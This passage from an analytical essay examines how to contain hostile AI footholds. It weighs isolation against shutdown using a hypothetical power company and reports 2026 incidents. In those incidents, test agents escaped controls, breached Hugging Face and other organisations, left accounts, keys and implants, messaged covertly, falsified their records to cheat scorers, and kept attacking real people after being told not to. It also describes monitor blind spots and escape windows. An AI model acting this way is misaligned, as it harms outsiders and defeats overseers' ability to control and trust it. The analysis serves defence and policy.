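An AI that keeps running during containment could also use the time to study its investigators or win them over. Gruetzemacher lists persuasion and deception among the ways a contained AI might resist removal. He considers a proposal to send another AI to hunt it down, but notes that the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. The power company reduced the danger to its investigators by stopping the agent, whose logs and disks they can examine without running it.

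Isolation may become much more costly if it lasts a year instead of three weeks. If three weeks cost the power company 5 and the cost grows evenly, a search with 90% sensitivity is worth up to about 21 weeks of isolation. After 30 weeks, isolation would have cost as much as a shutdown, and the company would still have the suspect equipment. A hospital would probably reach that point much sooner if its staff had to work without shared records or laboratory systems. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains, and that the harm would grow the longer eradication took.

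His answer is for governments to prepare for the isolation by securing supplies of food and medicine and building spare capacity into power systems, so that people could live through it. Leaders would be more willing to order containment if they expected the harm to be tolerable, and that willingness might also deter an AI that was counting on them to hesitate.

Such preparation also strengthens the case for shutting down first. If it cut the loss caused by a shutdown from 50 to 20 while containment still caused a loss of 5, investigating with 90% sensitivity would result in a loss of 16.8, only slightly less than the 20 from shutting down at once.

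Pressure to reconnect is a more awkward problem, because it could stop managers from shutting down when the search was too poor to rely on. Isolation affects customers and staff every day, while the foothold remains only a possibility. Suppose the search has a sensitivity of 30% and the managers give in and reconnect after a clean report. Their expected cost is 76.5, compared with 55 if they had shut down after the search and 50 if they had shut down at the start. Managers who doubt that they could resist the pressure may do better to shut down immediately, or to set the conditions for reconnecting on the first day and leave the decision to someone who is not responsible for keeping the power on.

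### The brief period before an escaped AI has backups

Gruetzemacher classifies hostile AIs by their capability and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A capable AI that has only just escaped is in what he calls the self-exfiltration window. It can operate independently, but it still depends on computers that defenders can identify, and it has no fallback if they disconnect those computers. Defenders who miss this chance may later face an AI that has embedded itself deeply and prepared for their countermeasures.

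Delay in this period makes the AI harder to contain. Suppose, for illustration, that an escaped AI has a 5% chance in each hour of setting up its first backup. The chance that it still has none is about 97% after half an hour and about 29% after a day. Early on, defenders might catch every copy by isolating one facility. Gruetzemacher expects the next step up from that to be large, because an AI that has spread beyond a single data centre has probably spread beyond two or three.

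The window is a reason to contain an AI quickly, which defenders can usually do without destroying anything. Because engineers can reverse a disconnection, they can act on much weaker evidence than they would need for a shutdown. By the earlier threshold, a fully effective pause that causes a loss of 5 is worthwhile at a probability of 0.5%, a tenth of the probability needed to justify a shutdown that causes a loss of 50.

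OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after its agents escaped their controls in 2026 and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Looking back, OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

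A pause can be very narrow. Axios also describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs.

A 30-minute rule helps only if monitoring detects the attack. Anthropic, another AI developer, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

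The argument for speed weakens once an escaped copy of the AI has had time to make backups. The power company's engineers had good reason to disconnect the network as soon as they saw the unexplained connections. But by the time the search ended, a copy that had already left would have had three weeks to make backups, and destroying the control network would not remove it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

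Staff with 30 minutes to act cannot wait for a government to decide. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without major new regulation, developers are probably the only people who could stop a hostile AI before it required more than Class 0 measures. He would leave Class 2 measures to the highest political authorities, but concedes that they may be unable to quickly get the very strong evidence he asks for.

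Somani and colleagues also rely on developers to act first, by writing and rehearsing escalation protocols and preparing fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would help agree on what counts as a loss of control and consider making reports compulsory. At present, the evidence comes mainly from pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring. Few outsiders check it, and an AI may behave differently in a test than in use. Somani and colleagues find no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

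Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise deployers and policymakers to ask, before an AI starts work, where it will operate, what it will be able to reach and what it will have permission to do. They give less weight to an AI's abilities and tendencies, because researchers do not agree on which ones could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. A power company that followed this advice would ask whether a scheduling agent needed any route to the control network. Removing unnecessary access would probably lower *q*, and would leave investigators fewer places to search if something went wrong.

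Stix and colleagues have less to offer a company that has already had an incident, because they call for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect but do not work them out. They describe a state much like the power company's, which they call suspended loss of control. An AI in this state will eventually cause a disaster but has not yet done so, perhaps because safeguards are holding it back, and people may not know this is their situation. Since nobody can rule it out, Stix and colleagues advise people to act as if it were the case and to keep up monitoring and controls. This precaution leads to lasting supervision instead of destruction. They also expect economic pressure to erode limits on what AI systems may do.

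The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning signs in an AI's behaviour. Isolated incidents in real use are at level 2, and consistent patterns across several deployments are at level 3. Level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The power company's agent would probably be at level 2 unless investigators found that it had deliberately hidden its connections. Such a scale is of limited use for hidden footholds because an AI that hides well leaves fewer signs to grade.

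Officials still benefit from agreeing on thresholds before a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members facing a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk, even though the scenario had the state funding that developer. The attackers were criminals using an AI, and officials might be even less certain when facing a hidden AI acting for itself.

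A bill that was before a US House committee in November 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems slowed or shut down after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, the kind of testing in which the Hugging Face breach began.

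Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear what a kill switch would shut off and when anyone would be justified in using it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI, and criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

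Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report, describes a California proposal that comes closer to containing first. The developer would have the initial duty to contain a dangerous system. The state would step in only in exceptional cases, if the developer could not or would not act, and would use a complete shutdown only as a last resort. The proposal would also cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Even 24 hours could be too long if an escaped AI was already making backups, so developers and operators would still have to decide on the first containment measures themselves.

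## How likely hidden footholds are: AI tests and the incidents of 2026

Whether defenders should investigate, shut down or reconnect depends on *q*, the probability that a foothold exists, and *s*, the chance that a search would find it. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer got out of test environments and attacked real organisations. Investigations of these attacks gave defenders their first real evidence about both numbers. The evidence bears on whether current systems can create footholds, whether they have done so, and whether investigators would know if they had.

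### Whether current systems could create a foothold

A working copy is the hardest foothold to create, because an AI has to obtain its weights, find computers that can run them and keep control of those computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluates them on the skills involved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success rates on these self-replication evaluations at over 60%, up from under 5% two years earlier. AISI ran the tests in controlled settings and cautioned against assuming that models would do as well in the real world.

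A real escape is less likely than success at any single step, because every step has to work. An AI with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. But many agents might try. With twenty independent attempts at 13% each, the chance of at least one success is about 94%, although each failure would give defenders another opportunity to notice.

Air, Volkov and colleagues have since combined hacking and self-replication in a single experiment. A shortage of suitable processors limits such copying on the internet, but a developer's own network already has both the processors and the weights. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an assessment that agents working inside AI companies plausibly have the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning running AIs that their developers do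 not control.

Persistent access requires much less, and the events of July 2026 leave little doubt that current agents can obtain it.

### What the agents left in OpenAI's network

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

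OpenAI described the incident in a technical report on 26 August 2026. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over an internal service that supplied software packages, and one of them created a lasting account there. Over the following days, agents installed add-ons that let them keep running commands. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI found the account and the add-ons only on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked the service out.

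The company took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. The first clean-up had removed the footholds OpenAI found, but agents running the same kind of task could still make new ones.

The events of 19 July are more worrying for anyone deciding whether to reconnect a network. Agents involved in the earlier activity had left key material in a storage area that anyone on the network could read. In a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found it and used it to make themselves administrators. OpenAI says these agents did not need to maintain an implant because they could produce new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. The key was a foothold even though one AI left it and another used it, and OpenAI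 does not suggest that the first intended this.

On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and ended six workloads that models had started. They also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised, removed "known footholds", and began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage. The rebuild probably lowered *q* the most.

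OpenAI also found code set to run later. Agents had replaced a trusted software image with their own, which a test machine would have started automatically if it had requested the original. The company found no evidence that any machine did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes another example, from work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Some agents set up "trip-wires" that would activate when they handed in their work and send information to other agents after the first had stopped running. These were small dormant implants, built to find out how the test was scored.

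### What the agents left at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company reported that it had removed the foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, and was changing others as a precaution. It had checked its published packages and software images and found them clean. It was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customer data. According to Elastic, a security vendor, Hugging Face later concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets.

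Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day and groups the final day's 1,130 actions under exfiltration, persistence and cleanup. So some of the agents were apparently still trying to keep their access when Hugging Face cut them off.

Another security vendor, writing in SC Media, recovered 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories. The files came from less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. They included a database password with no expiry date, which the vendor reported to the affected party. The vendor also found that the agents had changed a software image, but it could not tell why. Hugging Face's check of its own images makes it less likely that this change did lasting damage.

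### Whether any weights were copied

Agents stole credentials, source code and test data. OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no attempt by the agents to copy their own weights, but that does not establish that no copy left the network. Hugging Face's disclosure does not address the question, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess how far the compromise extended. The agents had little need of a copy, since OpenAI's computers were already running them and their tasks gave them no reason to keep running after the test.

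OpenAI nevertheless had trouble accounting for copies that it had made itself. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down and that its weights were locked away. On 29 July the company shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. OpenAI does not suggest that an AI had hidden it. But the company had missed this copy for six days, even though it had complete authority over its own network and was in the middle of a company-wide response.

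### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's belief that the agent carried out the whole attack to cheat on its test. OpenAI thinks its agents were looking for solutions online. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

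Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat but disagree about what the agents were trying to get. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and had worked out how to produce the answers the tests asked for. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

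The vendor in SC Media is less willing to infer that the agents had a narrow aim. The agents' tools could do far more than find test solutions, and the vendor saw nothing in the files to distinguish them from the tools of an intruder with broader goals. However, files are poor evidence of motive, and Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Those records make cheating the more likely explanation but do not settle the matter, partly because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material and could not rule out that it had misled them about a group of agents that included copies of itself.

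An agent's motive matters less to estimates of *q* than it might seem. An agent that wants a good score has no reason to maintain access after the test, but it may still leave behind accounts and keys that a later agent can use for its own purposes.

### The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. This figure does not show whether any of the code stayed on those systems, and deleting a package from a public index leaves installed copies in place.

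During AISI's own tests from 25 to 28 July, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Cyber Daily quotes the institute's finding of 19 separate actions in 10 of 122 runs. One model took 17 of the actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of the behaviour to Mythos 5 and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July and began investigating within an hour. It then ended the tests and quarantined the environments, according to Pinsent Masons.

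In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press that person to accept it. If the attempt had worked, the code could have become a foothold on other people's computers. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no real-world harm "to the best of our knowledge". All 19 actions targeted outsiders, so they provide no evidence about whether a model would copy its own weights.

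The test conditions made such behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. No one had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, either.

Mythos 5's reasoning included the claim that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They resumed the task in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone real as more of this information was added, but it still continued the attack in every sample. When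 the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. A seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, though the researchers suspect this was partly because it recognised that it might be in a test. They describe Mythos 5's behaviour as possible "motivated reasoning", in which a model finds excuses for whatever will complete its task. This explanation suggests single-minded pursuit of a task rather than a plan for survival. The models' answers were also a poor guide to their actions, which weakens the case for relying on an AI's own account of its footholds.

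The same habit makes such behaviour harder to detect. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions seem justified.

### How the known scope grew

What the public knew about OpenAI's agents kept expanding for months after Hugging Face first reported the breach.

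| What came to light | When it happened | Who made it public | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 21 July | 10 days |
| Agents were exchanging messages inside OpenAI's network | From May | OpenAI, 5 August | About 12 weeks |
| Agents left messages on more than ten outside sites | May–July | Outside investigators, September | About 4 months |
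| Agents probed 55 more websites | March–September | Asymmetric Security, 1 October | About 7 months |

Some of the delay came from people not acting on what they had seen. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

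OpenAI also revised its description of the incident as it learned more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He reasonably regards dated corrections like this as a sign of careful reporting, but they also show that the first version was incomplete.

The outside review could not fill all the gaps. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the period but say nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not examine the events of 19 July, when agents reused the leftover key. The public has only OpenAI's account of that episode, though the company says outside advisers, including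 the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its main findings.

In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI had known about this and not disclosed it. Other investigators then began looking for similar traces, including Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who told Reuters he had counted 18 further sites. Sydney Von Arx, whose group had found the wiki, counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Von Arx warned that all the estimates were incomplete. OpenAI did not say how many sites its agents had used. It said it was conducting a broader review and had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach.

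The Indian Express (2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, an outside forensic firm, then took only two days of work to identify 55 more websites that the agents had probed, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. The firm used public data. Probing a site is much less serious than breaking into it, and the firm does not claim that the agents left footholds on all of them. But the firm found signs that the agents had taken data from some sites through a messaging service that deletes its records after 12 hours by default, so nobody can now tell what they took.

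Asymmetric Security dates this activity from March to September, so it continued after OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the July attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar incidents, according to The Indian Express.

### Why public messages are weak evidence of hiding

The details that Reuters reports suggest a more ordinary explanation for the AI agents' messages on obscure websites than secret preparation to evade control. The agents apparently had to answer difficult research questions and could read the web but not post to it, though older wikis and link-shortening services accepted text from them anyway. Many of the messages concerned the same few questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa.

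The agents also made the messages easy to find by using the same strings of text and similar usernames on different sites, which is how investigators connected the sites. An AI that wanted to hide from people would have reason to avoid this.

The messages could count slightly against a strategy of concealment. Suppose, using invented percentages, that investigators start with a 5% probability that the agents were trying to hide a lasting presence. If agents with that aim would leave such public messages 20% of the time, and agents that only wanted to cheat would leave them 60% of the time, finding the messages lowers the probability to about 1.7%. If both would leave them equally often, the probability stays at 5%. To raise it, investigators would need a reason to think that hiding agents are more likely than cheating ones to leave public messages.

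Other behaviour is harder to interpret. From 14 June, the agents created private accounts on a website-scanning service, which limited what outsiders could see of their activity. They may have done this for privacy or to use features available only to account holders. Asymmetric Security thinks the agents' reasoning records, which OpenAI holds, could help settle this.

Agents in the July attack tried to falsify records of their own actions. At least 20% of those whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. These findings offer defenders only limited reassurance, because a method that deceives a scorer might also deceive an investigator.

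The contents of a message mainly determine whether it gives anyone a way back into a system. An answer about cancer rates in Iowa gives no access. But agents posted working passwords for Hugging Face on the board inside OpenAI's network, and other agents used them. An investigator should therefore check each message for usable credentials, whatever the agents that wrote it intended.

### What the incidents imply about *q*

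*q* depends heavily on the kind of foothold. Agents that broke into systems in July almost certainly left accounts, keys or code that remained until someone removed them, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face found some. No one has publicly confirmed that any of the 2026 incidents produced a hidden copy of a model's weights. Pistillo and colleagues, writing late in the year, classify the incidents as bounded losses of control, meaning that people can still contain them, though perhaps at great cost.

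These cases are not a fair sample, because people learned of them when something went visibly wrong, and most began in tests with safeguards switched off. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An ordinary company that rents an AI agent should therefore start with a much lower *q* than a laboratory testing an agent's hacking ability.

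The power company can't assume that the full reduction applies to its own case, because its engineers have already seen the agent open connections that its work did not require. Safeguards make misbehaviour rarer, but we can infer much less from them about what an agent has left behind once it has misbehaved.

Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of the UK institute's 122 runs, and none of the known attempts succeeded. So few runs cannot rule out occasional success. If the runs were independent and equally risky, and the institute would have noticed any success, the success rate could still be as high as about 2.4% per run, at 95% confidence. The runs involved several models, so the true uncertainty is greater.

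Even a very low rate can produce a high *q* if a network hosts enough agents. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving a foothold, 3,000 independent runs would leave at least one about 95% of the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. Those agents were not independent, because a discovery by one quickly became available to hundreds of others.

### What the incidents imply about *s*

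Investigators can detect nearly all the activity in a place they already know about. To check their coverage, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' main board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But this estimate covers only one board over a few days. It doesn't measure how many other places the agents had used, and outsiders were still finding new ones two months later.

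The overlap between separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many sites remain unfound. If two investigators search independently, the total number of sites is roughly the product of their two counts divided by the number both found. Reuters does not report how many sites Yoon and Von Arx had in common. If they shared 12, the total would be about 35, and together they would have found 84% of them. If they shared only 6, the total would be 69, and they would have found about half. Many of the investigators followed the same clues, such as repeated strings of text, so both would tend to miss sites without those clues, and the real total could be higher than either estimate.

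Before anyone suspects an incident, *s* is probably much lower. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week and people read about 50 of them, roughly 0.0001% of all activity. Detection therefore depends almost entirely on the monitors, and half of Anthropic's 40 simulated attacks escaped them in every trial.

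Three weeks of clean results should be good evidence about the machines and accounts the agent is known to have used, if the power company's investigators searched them, but very little evidence about anywhere else. If the agent left anything behind, it is most likely a working account or key, which the company can deal with by replacing every credential and rebuilding the systems the agent could reach. A copy of the agent's weights is much less likely, particularly because the company rents the agent and does not hold its weights. If a copy exists, it is probably on a computer that the company's investigators cannot search.

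## Whether a shutdown would reach the copies nobody has found

Replacing the power company's control network would not remove a copy on a computer elsewhere, so *e*, the share of the risk that a shutdown removes, may be far below 100%. The value of *e* depends on which machines a shutdown affects, what it does to them and where the footholds are.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent against the rogue system. He assumes that the AI has spread across the world or soon will, and that the government already knows it to be an imminent and catastrophic threat. Defenders who only suspect a foothold know much less,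 so a measure that looks doubtful under his assumptions would be even harder for them to justify.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead detonated high above the Earth sends out a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. The aim would be to wreck the electronics an AI runs on. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it. Long cables pick up more energy.

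The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear warhead is strong over only a fairly small area. It reaches full strength on the ground only if the warhead explodes below about 100 kilometres. The pulse then affects more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Vermeer estimates that fields above 75% of the peak would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Larger warheads would help little, because the field strength levels off as yield increases. The detonations would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes. An AI with copies in areas not yet hit might use the delay to prepare.

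Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, which would cut the 500 volts in the example to 50. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that the construction of large computing facilities, the most likely targets, shields them especially well. He doubts that anyone could learn the real effect without setting off a pulse. An unplugged disk in a metal cabinet would probably be among the last things to fail.

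The power grid might suffer more than the data centres. Vermeer therefore says that a pulse makes sense only if it would hurt the AI's ability to threaten people more than people's ability to respond. If the AI could restore itself from backups or operate shielded robots, humans would have crippled the computers, communications and electricity they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also retaliate, because without prior agreement the detonations would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer thinks the necessary conditions may be extremely unlikely to all hold, and concludes that a pulse may not be viable. Where authorities can identify particular targets, he expects cutting the power to a data centre or a region to work better.

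### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop an AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that routes traffic, disabling the system that looks up addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and equipment.

If the companies that run the internet's backbone all stopped announcing routes to their networks, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and many are abroad. Automatic safeguards might reverse the change, and a capable AI might find its own routes through smaller networks.

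The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and losing it might disrupt people more than the AI.

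Physical disconnection would be harder to bypass, but the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would still work. Vermeer considers complete disconnection physically impossible in time to be useful.

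Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety, military operations and the control of industrial equipment. Vermeer judges that interfering with routing or address lookups might be feasible, at least temporarily, but would not remove the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and organise that work without the internet.

### AI sent against the rogue system

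Vermeer's remaining option is to release software that competes with the rogue AI or hunts it. He discusses two versions, both speculative.

"Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They would need to break into systems and adapt faster than the AI could remove them. Their designers might add an off-switch to use after the crisis, but the AI could find it and shut the vermin off. Even if the vermin worked, they could do a great deal of damage, because they would occupy computers that people also need.

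A "hunter/killer" AI would instead find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It would have to be strong enough to win and still obey people, which Vermeer thinks may be impossible. One advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for processors. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and less destructive, but warns that people might lose control of them too.

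An AI tool that searches for copies through networks cannot reach a disk that is not connected to one, and an internet shutdown would confine the tool as well as the copies. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then the internet shutdown, and the pulse as a last resort. He accepts that even this combination might fail.

### What a cut leaves in place

The table shows what would happen to each kind of foothold under three simpler measures.

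| Foothold | Network cut | Power cut | Replacing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Keeps running but loses contact with other machines | Stops, and may restart when power returns | Disappears if it was on that equipment |
| Copy stored offline | Survives | Survives | Survives on any disk that nobody replaces |
| Working credential | Is useless from outside until the connection returns | Works again when power returns | Still works unless someone cancels it |
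| Dormant implant | Can still act at a set time | Does nothing until power returns | Disappears with the machine that held it |

A power cut could even activate an implant that is triggered by a restart. Operators rushing to restore hundreds of machines would also have little time to inspect each one. Backups made after the agent gained access may contain the foothold, so restoring from them could reinstall it.

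### How a clean search lowers the value of a shutdown

A search changes *e* as well as *q*. After investigators have searched some places well and found nothing, any remaining foothold is more likely to be in the places they searched badly or not at all. A shutdown that affects only the well-searched places will therefore remove little of the remaining risk.

Suppose again that 100 of a thousand power companies have a foothold. Fifty are in the control networks, and the other 50 are elsewhere, perhaps on rented servers or at suppliers. Investigators search only the control networks and find 45 of the 50 footholds there. That leaves 955 companies with clean reports, and 55 of them still have a foothold. Only five of those are in a control network, so replacing the networks would remove 9% of the remaining risk, compared with 50% before the search. With the costs used earlier (50 for a shutdown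 and 1,000 for a foothold left in place), replacing all 955 networks would cost 47,750 and prevent losses of 5,000.

The managers of these companies could easily make the wrong decision. Their residual probability is 5.8%, slightly above the 5% threshold that applies when a shutdown removes all the risk. They would therefore shut down if they assumed that replacing the network would eliminate the risk.

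The result is different if the search is poor and most of the footholds it misses are in the systems being replaced. Suppose 90 footholds are in the control networks and 10 are elsewhere, and investigators find only 30% of those in the networks. Of the 73 footholds they miss, 63 are in the networks. Replacing the networks at the 973 companies with clean reports would cost 48,650 and prevent losses of 63,000.

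Managers may also be unsure how skilled the AI was. That affects both numbers at once, because an AI that is good at leaving footholds is probably good at putting them out of reach. Suppose they think these two cases equally likely:

- A clumsy agent has a 1% chance of having left a foothold, and a shutdown would remove 90% of the risk.
- A skilled agent has a 19% chance of having left one, and a shutdown would remove 10% of the risk.

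A shutdown lowers the probability of a foothold by 0.9 percentage points if the agent was clumsy and 1.9 if it was skilled, an average of 1.4. Multiplying the average *q* (10%) by the average *e* (50%) gives five points, which is too high. The managers want a shutdown mainly because they fear a skilled agent, but a shutdown is less likely to remove a skilled agent than a clumsy one. Their uncertainty about where footholds are therefore does not justify destroying equipment that they have no reason to think contains one.

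### Denying an AI the means to act

Supporters of a shutdown can reply that they do not need to erase every copy if they can keep the copies from running or communicating. Gruetzemacher argues that containment can leave an AI in existence so long as it cannot operate freely. He says an AI operating globally needs data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, though it might survive in one region with fewer of these. A shutdown that denied the AI some of these resources could prevent a catastrophe even if it removed no footholds.

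That gain lasts only while the shutdown does, unless defenders use the time to find copies. Suppose investigators can find and remove a tenth of the remaining copies each week, and the shutdown prevents the AI from making more. They would remove about 65% in ten weeks and 88% in twenty. If a fifth of the copies were on offline disks that no search would reach, the figures would be 52% and 70%. Without the shutdown, an AI that made new copies as fast as investigators removed old ones could survive indefinitely.

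Few societies could tolerate twenty weeks without electricity or the internet. Denying an AI suitable processors might be easier to sustain. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, for AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Authorities could then withhold computing power from an AI while hospitals and telephones kept running. The proposal would need international agreement to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip, and engineers would have to make it hard to bypass. A hidden copy could still use chips sold without it.

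Local measures are a better answer for the near future. Vermeer leaves out options such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres because he is looking for global ones, so his poor opinion of the global options is not evidence that local ones would fail. He expects local measures to be critical to any wider strategy, and thinks governments that coordinated beforehand could respond quickly at local, regional and national level.

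Whether a shutdown reaches every copy depends mostly on timing. In the earlier example of an escaped AI setting up its first backup, isolating its original data centre within the first half-hour would very probably catch every copy, but isolating it after three weeks would have almost no chance. Even the most severe measure at that one site would not make up for the delay.

Local measures can also be more precisely targeted. Large data centres normally have their own generators, so a regional blackout could cut power to homes while the AI's computers kept running. Engineers at the site could switch off both the grid supply and the generators without affecting homes.

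### What large outages cost

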